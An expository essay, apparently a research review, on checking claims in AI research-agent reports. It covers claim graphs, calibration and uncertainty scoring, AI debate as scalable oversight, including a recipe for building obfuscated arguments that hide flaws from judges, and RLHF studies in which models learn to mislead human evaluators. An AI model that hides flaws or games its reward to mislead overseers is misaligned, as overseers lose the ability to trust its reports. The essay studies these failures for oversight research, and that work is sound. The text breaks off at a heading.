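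A plain list of arrows doesn't show whether a conclusion needs all of its supporting claims or any one of them. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) uses a prompt for drawing graphs in which each dependency is just a pair, such as "1->2", so arrows from A, B and C to the conclusion look the same in both cases. The prompt does include a useful rule that a dependency should be kept even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. One of its examples incorrectly factors x² + 2x + 15 as (x + 3)(x − 5), and the model answer still links that step to the later ones, so readers can see what the mistake affects.

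Finding the first wrong claim is only part of a repair. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li et al., 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, distinguishes the place where an error starts from the later steps that reuse it, and notes that accepting a local correction does not show that the final result is now correct. For example, if an editor adds "in mild weather" to claim 7, the sentence "So every route is within range of a battery bus" and the recommendation both remain unchanged.

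*Plato's Cave* (Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, 2026) goes further and passes doubts along the links automatically. A language model turns a scientific paper into a graph of at most 16 nodes, each with one of ten roles such as hypothesis, method or result. Agents then search the web and score every node on six qualities, including the credibility of its sources and the strength of its evidence. Low trust in a node lowers confidence in the nodes that depend on it. The overall score is higher when a reliable chain connects the hypothesis to the conclusion, and lower when cutting only a little of the graph would disconnect them.

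The system can combine the trust scores of several parent nodes, for example by taking their minimum or mean. The bus example shows that neither is quite right. Leaving out the other terms in the formula, trust scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 give a minimum of 0.8 and a mean of 0.83, both close to the correct 0.864. If B is false, the minimum falls to 0 and the mean to 0.57, while the correct value is 0.72. If A is false, the mean is still 0.53, while the correct value is 0. A rule that doesn't record which claims are alternatives will lower trust too much for some errors and too little for others.

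In a pilot on 104 papers, the scores agreed moderately with rough labels set in advance. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues present this as a study of their system rather than a comparison with other methods. The 16-node limit would also be tight for a report with hundreds of claims.

A graph of claims drawn after a text is written depends on how someone reads the text. Even in mathematics, finding a dependency in informal writing means interpreting the source, according to *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026), which proposes recording the evidence for each interpretation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes claim graphs as an aid to scientific discussion, but says that no such graph is exhaustive or can replace the written argument.

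It seems better for the writer to record the links while writing. The cosmology paper *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026) comes with a machine-readable register that gives each scientific claim an identifier, pointers to the figures, numbers and code behind it, and links to the claims it depends on. A reader who doubts one result can look up all the claims that depend on it. A research agent could keep a similar register, but it might leave out a premise for the same reason it overlooked that premise earlier.

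### Whether a step depends on the premise it cites

Just as removing a source can show whether an answer depends on it, changing a premise and having the model reason again can show which steps depend on that premise. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) applies this test to GPT-4o on 50 artificial logic puzzles whose correct proofs are known. The puzzles use made-up words, as in "every wumpus is a tumpus". The test replaces one such word in a premise with a new one and counts a step as dependent on the premise if the step's conclusion changes. Measured against the known proofs, the test had an F1 score of 0.806, compared with 0.343 for a baseline that only checks whether repeated answers to the same puzzle agree.

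In 30 cases a step cited a premise but did not change when the premise did. A worked example in the paper points to a flaw in the test, so these cases may not show that the model gives reasons it doesn't use. One puzzle contains the premises "Stella is a bonkus" and "bonkuses are bunkuses", from which the model concludes that Stella is a bunkus. The test replaces "bonkus" with "zqbonkus" in every premise, so it still follows that Stella is a bunkus, and even a model that relied fully on the first premise would give the same conclusion. When the test changed the word in the first premise alone, which breaks the chain, it detected that the conclusion depended on that premise.

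Nakamura acknowledges this blind spot. By the main test, 33 of the 50 puzzles had a right answer but a step that did not use a premise it needed, and all 33 involved premises that introduce an individual, like the one about Stella. (An earlier version of the study, which had two procedural errors, reported 14.) The result is therefore weak evidence of how often models cite premises they don't use.

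A test on a report needs the same care. Changing the range in claim 7 from 250 to 240 km should not change the advice, because 240 km still covers the longest route. Changing it to 180 km should reverse the advice for that route. If the agent still recommends battery buses everywhere at 180 km, claim 7 did not determine its advice, perhaps because most of the pages it read favour battery buses. The written argument still depends on claim 7, so a councillor who relies on that argument should check it. A developer who wants to fix the agent also needs the test result, because it shows that correcting claim 7 would not change the agent's advice.

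### Errors that belong to no single claim

Checking each sentence of an answer doesn't reveal what the answer omits. When Wanner and colleagues removed the key fact from answers to single-answer questions, factual precision rose slightly, from 82.6 to 82.8 percent. Catching an omission requires a list of what the answer should contain. Judged against a list drawn from source documents, 54 percent of these answers lacked at least one vital piece of information before the key fact was removed, and 68 percent did afterward. For open-ended questions, the share rose only from 87 to 91 percent, because nearly every answer already lacked something on the list.

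Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build such a list of reference facts from pages retrieved for the question. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the topic, and a weighted sum of the two ratings determines how much the fact counts. Biographies written by six fairly small or older models covered between 3 and 11 percent of the reference facts, although the models did better on the most important ones. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are weaker on completeness (the share of reference facts they cover) than on precision (the share of their own claims that the evidence supports). Their figures support this for two of the three sets of questions, but on the third, half the models scored higher on completeness.

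A list built from retrieved pages can't include what the search missed. None of the five sources in the bus example gives a winter range, so a list drawn from them wouldn't either. One-sided answers, which DeepTRACE also measures, have the same problem if the search found only one side. Working backwards from the conclusion does better, because anyone who asks what must be true for a bus to finish the longest route in January will realize they need its winter range, and can then see that no source gives one.

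Counting copied sources as independent understates the chance that they are all wrong. Suppose a single range test has a 20 percent chance of misleading readers about winter. The chance that three independent tests would all mislead is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. But sources 2, 4 and 5 rest on one test, so the chance that all three mislead is still 20 percent, 25 times as high. Checking each source separately would not reveal this error.

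Finally, the doubt may be spread thinly over many claims. Suppose a conclusion needs all 12 of its claims, each of which is true with probability 0.97, independently of the others:

P(conclusion) = 0.97¹² ≈ 0.69

No claim looks suspicious, yet the conclusion fails almost one time in three. The order of checking doesn't matter, because all 12 claims are equally doubtful and equally necessary. Confirming one claim raises the conclusion's probability only from 0.69 to 0.72, and a reader would have to confirm nine to reach 0.9. If the conclusion still held with any two of the claims false, its probability would be above 0.99.

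### Obfuscated arguments

Some researchers hoped that AI systems could do this searching for people. Debate is a proposal for supervising AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One system defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims, and another picks a subclaim to attack. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. If the attacker can find the weak point, that person never has to read the whole argument.

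Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported in 2020 that the attacker often can't. They ran debates on physics questions with people in all the roles, and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. It has four features:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
2. A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
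3. The argument is so large that no simple way of searching it is likely to turn up a flaw.
4. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Suppose an honest debater defends a true conclusion with an argument that is just as long and would also fail if a few steps were wrong. The dishonest opponent replies that there must be a flaw somewhere but can't point to it. The honest debater would like to answer that the opponent would have found a flaw if one existed. The last premise is that the honest debater cannot convince the judge of this, either because it isn't true or because the reason to believe it is an intuition the judge doesn't share.

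The judge then sees nearly the same thing in both debates. In each, one side argues that a flaw is unlikely enough for the judge to trust the argument, and the other argues that it is too likely. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. The judge can't tell which debate this is without checking enough steps to expect to find a flaw if there is one.

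Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. An honest debater can show with a quick test that the number is not prime, and can prove that the test works. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this case to defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn that checking the proof of the test is much easier than factoring, whereas a judge had no such clue in the physics arguments.

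They also give a recipe for making obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should help support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024, so at least one is almost certainly false, but the debater doesn't know which.

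Honest arguments in these debates were not much easier to check. Two that Barnes and Christiano published had about 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step. They conclude that one can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would expose it if it were wrong. This is possible if the argument is short, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong.

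A research agent can produce something similar without being dishonest. If it fills each gap in a long argument with a plausible statement, readers may face many claims that each look nearly certain, with no sign of which one is false. A few spot checks may not help. The post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports that letting language-model judges check a few statements in a debate raised their failure rate by up to 7.5 percentage points. In some of the debates they got wrong, the judges had used a check on a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater.

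### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, marks its probability as too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly. The prover gains if it marked the estimator's errors in the right direction, and gains more for larger errors.

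Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that it cannot find itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists for any prover and needs limited extra computation, although the guarantee holds on average over questions and not for every one.

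An estimator that can assign doubt freely could also defeat honest arguments, by giving low probabilities to many true subclaims. To rule this out, honest arguments have to be stable. Suppose the probability that any given subclaim differs from its true value is at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, however these errors are combined and whatever the size of ε:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

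A small ρ means that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of asking whether most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, the majority disappears when a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all studies) turn out to be flawed. Choosing that quarter at random gives each favourable study an ε of 1/4 and always overturns the conclusion, so ρ = 4.

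By the same reasoning, ρ = n/k for a conclusion that rests on n true claims and fails when any k of them are false. A conclusion that needs all 12 of its claims has ρ = 12. If it fails only when three of the 12 are false, ρ = 4. A conclusion that needs A and at least one of B and C fails if A is false or if B and C are both false, so ρ = 2.

With d rounds of debate, the number of debates needed before training has a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power d. For three rounds, this is 64 when ρ = 4 and 1,728 when ρ = 12. Picking one of 12 subclaims at random in each round would also take about 1,728 debates to find a single flaw, so the new rules don't reduce the number of debates needed when an argument depends on every one of its steps. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, so the prover has to split each claim into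 only a few parts.

The definition in an early version of the paper used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. A version from July 2026 changes the definition and corrects the error. Both versions require stability only so that honest provers can win. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are correct.

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes objects that this leaves the original problem unsolved. Barnes points out that the problem was always to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that one can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020, and it excludes arguments in which every step has to be right. Irving agreed with Barnes's broader point that the paper should not greatly change anyone's view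 of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. We don't yet know how many important questions have stable arguments.

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They then ask whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if the pieces are independent. A judge probably could not tell this about the three sources behind claim 7.

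*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) seems to be the only attempt so far to train models this way from end to end. Guan and Hou used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent with no clear upward trend. The smallest prover hardly changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. Their results show that the training is hard to get working. Because they did not measure obfuscation, we still don't know whether the training would expose hidden flaws if it worked.

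An agent can make a report more stable without any debate. It could look for winter tests by operators who ran their own buses, describe a fallback such as charging at the terminus, or limit its advice to routes of up to 150 km a day. With that limit, the range could fall 40 percent below 250 km before any bus failed to reach the depot, so claim 7 could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

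## Where the model's confidence drops

Ranking claims by importance and risk requires a probability that each one is false. The reader in the bus example already had these probabilities, but most readers don't. The model that wrote the report could supply them, provided its confidence drops where its claims are wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the claims it rates at 80 percent, 80 percent should be true. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N claims into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

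ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b. Discrimination is the ability to rank false claims below true ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

Suppose two models score the 12 claims in the bus report, of which only claim 7 is wrong:

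| | Claim 7 | Each other claim | ECE | AUROC | Chance of reaching claim 7 in three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1 | 100% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, because 11 of its 12 claims are true, but the councillor can't use its scores to decide which claim to check first. Model B is badly calibrated but puts claim 7 at the top of the list. A reader looking for errors therefore needs discrimination first. Calibration matters for deciding when to stop checking or estimating how likely the conclusion is.

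A model's confidence can be close to its accuracy on average and still barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In *DualStake* (2026), Xu, Liang and colleagues tested search agents on eight sets of questions. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that softens a model's confidence after training, cut one agent's average ECE (the gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.518 to 0.151, the lowest of all the methods compared. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and is 0.5 at chance, fell from 0.552 to 0.538. On seven of the eight sets, the published figures are consistent with an agent that reports about 50 percent confidence in every answer. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a similar correction gave an ECE of 0.013 and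 an AUROC of 0.495 on trivia questions.

### What the confidence is about

Suppose the agent had kept the condition in claim 7 and written that a battery bus runs 250 km on one charge in mild weather. A number beside that claim could mean at least three things (the values are invented):

| What the confidence is about | In the bus report | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The source says this | The range test gives 250 km in mild weather. | 0.99 |
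| The source is right | A bus in city service really runs 250 km in mild weather. | 0.80 |
| The merged conclusion follows | If so, battery buses can serve the longest route all year. | 0.30 |

If the report prints 0.99 beside the claim, the number is correct for the first row, but a councillor may well apply it to the third. If "in winter" were restored, the confidence for even the first row would drop to nearly zero.

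Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, built a research agent that attaches confidence scores to claims. They say the score reflects how well the evidence gathered so far supports the current step, not the chance that the final answer is right. The agent computes these scores while answering sub-questions, and a separate component later writes the conclusion from the agent's notes. On a benchmark of difficult searches, the agent's normalized expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.34, compared with 0.36 to 0.53 for six other models, so all of them were far from calibrated.

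A report's wording also conveys confidence, and it seems least reliable for conclusions merged from several sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole warrants something weaker or narrower. They extract a report's main conclusions and run two agents over all the documents the report cites, one to collect support for each conclusion and the other to look for limits and counter-evidence. A model then groups the findings by topic and rates the smoothing from 1 (none) to 5.

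In one example, a report concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than an older one. Two of the cited papers supported this, but one of them also contained a table in which the older method scored higher on one test. A checker that looked only for support would have passed the claim.

Singha Roy and colleagues ran seven systems on four sets of research questions. About a quarter of the conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, which they consider materially misleading. So did about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and between 85 and 93 percent of those from Gemini Deep Research. Language models did all the extracting and judging, so the differences between systems are more informative than the exact rates.

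*ConflictScore* (2026) uses a simpler test for overconfidence, which flags a claim if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The test would not flag claim 7, because its three sources agree.

### Four ways to score a claim

**Agreement across samples.** One can run the model several times on the same prompt and see whether the claim comes back. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, write the simplest version as:

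score(s) = (1/m) × Σ P(answer yⱼ implies claim s), summed over m further answers

If four further answers imply the claim with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.5. More elaborate versions match claims with claims, turn each claim into a question, or build a graph of claims and answers. None did better than this simple version, and scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. The method needs m more answers, often ten or twenty, which is a lot if each takes hundreds of searches. It fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

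A model assigns a probability to each word it writes, so a claim's score can be the product of the probabilities of its words. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) reports that this added less than 0.1 seconds to the 2.2 seconds a small model took to answer. But a low probability can also mean that the model had several good ways to phrase a true statement. A high probability can also mislead, because models become more confident in statements that appear in the retrieved text, whether or not they are true.

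A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input while the model writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize invented names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a method based on agreement across samples.

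Running a probe takes very little compute, but training one requires labels. Obeso and colleagues had a model with web search label the entities. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, this labeling model found 80.6 percent of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities. Probes also need access to the activations, which users of commercial agents don't have. A probe can also miss kinds of errors that its labels leave out. Claim 7, for example, contains no invented name or date, and its figure of 250 km is in the source.

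The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. That number is usually too high, and searching makes the overconfidence worse. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that a small model got wrong both with and without tools. On one set, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 0.879 without search, 0.901 with search, and 0.948 after it was trained to search. Tools that run code instead lowered confidence in wrong answers to mathematics problems, from 0.968 to 0.868 on one set. A plausible web page gives the model no reason to doubt its answer, but a program can do so by crashing or returning an absurd number.

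### LoVeC: training a model to state better numbers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, trained models to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, in the same pass as the answer. Training by reward needs a way to grade the scores. A checker with access to evidence first gives each sentence a factuality f, and then the reward compares f with the stated confidence c, both scaled to run from 0 to 1:

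r = λ × (1/n) × Σ [1 + (f × log c + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)) / R]

The sum runs over the n sentences, and λ and R are constants that set the scale. The logarithm penalizes confident errors heavily. For a single sentence, the published code defines the loss L as −ln c if the sentence is true and −ln(1 − c) if it is false. It then computes 10 × (1 − L/6.91), raises the absolute value of the result to the power 1.5, restores the original sign, and adds 1.5 if the sentence is true.

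A true sentence with a score of 9 has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105, which gives 9.85, then 30.9 after the power, and a reward of 32.4 with the bonus. A false sentence with the same score has a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30, which gives 6.67 and a reward of 17.2, so a confident error still earns a sizable reward. But a false sentence with a score of 10 earns −31.6, while one with a score of 1 earns 30.9, almost as much as the true sentence. The training therefore does little to discourage false sentences as long as the model marks them as doubtful.

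Moving from 9 to 10 gains 0.7 points if the sentence is true and loses 48.8 if it is false. A model that maximizes its reward should therefore write 10 only when it is more than about 98.5 percent sure.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models in two settings. In free-form tagging, the model writes its own answer and scores it along the way. In iterative tagging, it scores a fixed text one sentence at a time, with access to its earlier scores. Iterative tagging allows a fair comparison because every method scores the same sentences. These are the iterative results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. "Rank correlation" measures how well the scores rank sentences by factuality.

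| Method | Varied topics: calibration error | Varied topics: rank correlation | Biographies: calibration error | Biographies: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6.0 | 9.1 | 24.1 | 1.2 |
| Agreement across samples (LUQ) | 21.5 | 56.8 | 29.5 | 63.8 |
| LoVeC, imitation only | 15.2 | 51.1 | 25.8 | 56.0 |
| LoVeC, reward as above (GRPO) | 2.5 | 57.0 | 4.2 | 64.7 |
| LoVeC, preference pairs (DPO) | 5.0 | 60.4 | 7.3 | 65.6 |

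Each preference pair contained the same sentences, once with correct scores and once with random ones. Both training methods greatly improved calibration, including on the biographies, which were not in the training data. LUQ was badly calibrated but ranked sentences almost as well as the trained models did. On varied topics, the untrained model had a calibration error of only 6 percent but could hardly rank sentences, much like Model A.

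For someone looking for errors, LoVeC's main advantage over LUQ is speed. It processed 792 questions about 20 times faster because it doesn't need additional samples. Averaging the two methods' scores improved the rank correlation by about five points, so they seem to detect partly different errors.

LoVeC scores whole sentences, so a low score doesn't show which part of a sentence is doubtful. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to give each claim its own confidence while reasoning, so that it can filter out doubtful claims before answering. Filtering may remove errors, but the reader no longer sees where the doubt was.

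Other methods put the doubt into words. LoGU trains models to flag uncertain claims as they write, and linguistic calibration adds phrases such as "I believe" or "I am 70% uncertain". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead rewrites a finished answer with hedges chosen to match a calibrated score. Such phrases read more naturally than numbers, but software can't easily sort 300 claims by them. (How readers react to either form is a separate matter.)

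### SpanUQ and errors that the model repeats

A probe can also learn to predict agreement across samples without generating the samples. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, published a method of this kind in July 2026. To make the training labels, they had a model answer each of 20,000 prompts once and then 20 more times with more randomness. Another model split the first answer into claims and judged whether each of the 20 samples supported or contradicted each claim:

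uncertainty = contradicting samples / (supporting samples + contradicting samples)

If 12 samples support a claim, 3 contradict it and 5 don't mention it, its uncertainty is 3/15 = 0.2. The probe learned to find the claims in an answer and predict their uncertainty from the activations in a single pass, which made it 10 to 20 times faster than sampling.

Five people also checked 2,000 of the claims and judged 18.6 percent incorrect. The last column below, calculated from the published error rates, shows the share of these errors a reader would reach by checking only the 20 percent of claims with the highest uncertainty.

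| Method (on Qwen3-14B) | AUROC on labels from the 20 samples | Errors reached by checking one claim in five |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.50 | 20% |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 29% |
| Word probabilities | 0.60 | 35% |
| Agreement across 10 samples | 0.81 | 31% |
| Simpler probe | 0.88 | 45% |
| SpanUQ | 0.94 | 55% |

SpanUQ leads in both columns, and finding 55 percent of the errors with a fifth of the work would be a real help. The comparison puts stated confidence and agreement at some disadvantage, because the versions tested gave one score to a whole answer. The simpler probe had an advantage because it received the correct boundaries of each claim. The AUROC column also favors methods that measure agreement, because the labels come from agreement. Agreement across 10 samples did slightly worse than word probabilities when measured against human judgment.

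Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels miss errors that recur identically in every sample. If all 20 samples repeat a false date, the claim's uncertainty is 0 and the probe learns to treat such claims as safe. People judged 5.8 percent of the claims in the lowest-uncertainty group to be false. In a report with 200 such claims, about 12 would be wrong, and a reader who followed the scores would check them last. The opposite mistake is less harmful. Of the claims with high uncertainty, 22.3 percent were correct, so the reader would check a few claims unnecessarily.

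### Answers built from retrieved sources

The tests of LoVeC, SpanUQ and the agreement methods used answers that models wrote from memory. In a research report, the model may have copied a claim correctly from a bad source or garbled a good one. Fadeeva and colleagues treat these cases separately in a method called FRANQ. For a claim c:

P(c is true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful)

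A claim is "faithful" if the retrieved text implies it. A checker estimates P(faithful). For long answers, P(true if faithful) is estimated from the probabilities of the claim's words with the sources present, and P(true if unfaithful) from their probabilities with the sources removed. The estimates are then calibrated on about 500 labelled claims.

Suppose claim 7 has a 5 percent chance of being faithful, and is true with probability 0.9 if faithful and 0.3 if not. The formula gives 0.045 + 0.285 = 0.33, so a reader would check it early. Now suppose claim 11, that battery buses are quieter, cited the cost study by mistake. Its chance of being faithful would be just as low. But the model learned in training that battery buses are quiet, so P(true if unfaithful) might be 0.97, and the total would also be 0.97. FRANQ would pass the claim and leave the bad citation in place, which is reasonable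 for a method designed to detect false claims rather than unsupported ones.

On long answers from four small models, FRANQ usually beat simpler scores, but none of the methods was good. FRANQ's main version scored between 0.08 and 0.17 on the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average share of flagged claims that are actually false, so most of its flags would be false alarms. These scores are much lower than the AUROCs of over 0.9 for answers from memory, although AUROC is more forgiving when errors are rare.

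A further experiment used short answers and had GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages. The checker's estimate of faithfulness ranked answers no better than chance on one measure, because an answer can faithfully repeat a false passage and still be wrong. The model's confidence without the sources was the most useful single signal. This signal works for facts the model could have learned in training, but hardly for details such as the length of a city's bus routes. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) also score separately whether the passage comes from the right source and whether the answer agrees with it. They detect up to 77 percent of inconsistent answers.

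When the model is asked for its confidence also matters. Xu and colleagues asked agents for their confidence after the last search and again after the answer. The earlier number was better calibrated in all four models they tested, though the later one sometimes ranked answers slightly better. Altering the model's activations at the earlier number changed the later number far more than altering them at the answer itself. The later number therefore seems to be largely a repeat of the first estimate rather than an assessment of the written answer, which is a problem if most errors arise in the writing.

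They then trained agents on both numbers. The reward for a confidence c is (2q − 1) × c, where q is the correctness of the answer and c is limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent that is 60 percent sure of an answer gets the highest average reward by stating 0.9, so agents learn to separate likely from unlikely answers more than to state exact probabilities. AUROC rose from 0.552 to 0.712 and ECE fell from 0.518 to 0.178, with no loss of accuracy. The questions had short answers, and the agents used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

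*When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) found that conflicting sources don't reliably make a model less certain. Adding a wrong document to a right one lowered certainty, especially when the wrong one came first. But adding a right document in front of a wrong one made four models more certain, even though the two documents conflicted. In *URAG* (2026), irrelevant documents lowered accuracy and certainty for most retrieval methods on two sets of questions but made no difference on a third, which the model could already answer well.

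Comparing repeated drafts is probably even worse at exposing repeated errors when a model works from sources. Suppose the agent drafts the bus report 20 times from the same five sources. Nearly every draft will contain the figure of 250 km, and if the model tends to drop the words "mild weather", nearly every draft will omit them. Claim 7 would then rank among the safest in the report because the drafts agree on it. Starting each draft with a new search would help only if some searches turned up a winter test. A checker that compares claim 7 with the range test is more likely to catch the error, because the comparison shows the missing condition no matter how many drafts omit it.

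## What training rewards do to checkability

Comparing a claim with its source takes time, so developers often train models on a quicker signal, such as whether a person approves of the answer. As the bus example showed, this can reinforce answers that only look right. Rewarding claims supported by their sources comes closer to what a reader needs, but models have learned shortcuts to that reward too.

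### Rewarding approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this training affects people's ability to spot wrong answers.

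In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a small model received a question about a long story and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. In their programming task, another small model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The researchers then had 35 freelancers judge the arguments and 10 students judge the programs, without telling the judges whether an output came from before or after training. The freelancers could consult the story but had only three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

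| Task | What the reward was based on | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Preferences of chatbot users on any topic | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's headline increases of 24.1 and 18.3 percent are in percentage points, since they are the differences in the first and last rows. Across all answers, right and wrong, approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely improved. Someone guessing between two answers would accept about half of the wrong ones, so after training, the freelancers did worse on wrong answers than if they had guessed.

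The evaluators tried at least as hard after training as before. The freelancers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the outputs had changed. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one programming example, the program from before training passed 58.3 percent of the full set of tests and the one from after training passed 26.8 percent, but only the later program passed every test the evaluator thought of.

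Wen and colleagues noticed in a pilot that people check programs with two or three simple tests, so they based the programming reward on passing the two easiest tests, without using human preferences. This reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the gap between the reward and correctness, rather than reward training itself, made the models more misleading.

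### Objections to the study

The reading result has since come into serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. It could therefore reward a plausible argument but could not determine whether the answer was right.

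The model in training was hardly better informed, because the code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 480. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6 percent of the shortened stories in the training set didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, the model had little to learn except how to persuade. When they repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

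Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering instead of after. Accuracy now rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50. They also ran a version that kept the newer model and the new prompts but withheld the story again. Their test for reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the developers wanted) was whether accuracy fell as the reward rose. In this version it no longer fell, though it stayed close to chance. The test is rather strict, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance could still be getting more persuasive. They also didn't repeat the experiment with human judges, and they reran only the setting based on chatbot preferences.

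Wen and colleagues argue in a reply alongside the critique that shortening texts is common in training software. They say they withheld the story on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long text either. A reader objects in a comment on the same page that the original paper presents its setup as standard practice and mentions neither choice.

The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also agree that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

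The study is therefore weak evidence about well-run training on preferences, but better evidence about what happens when rewards are given without access to the source. Someone who rates a research report without opening its citations is in much the same position as the study's reward model, whose input didn't include the story.

### Rewarding citations

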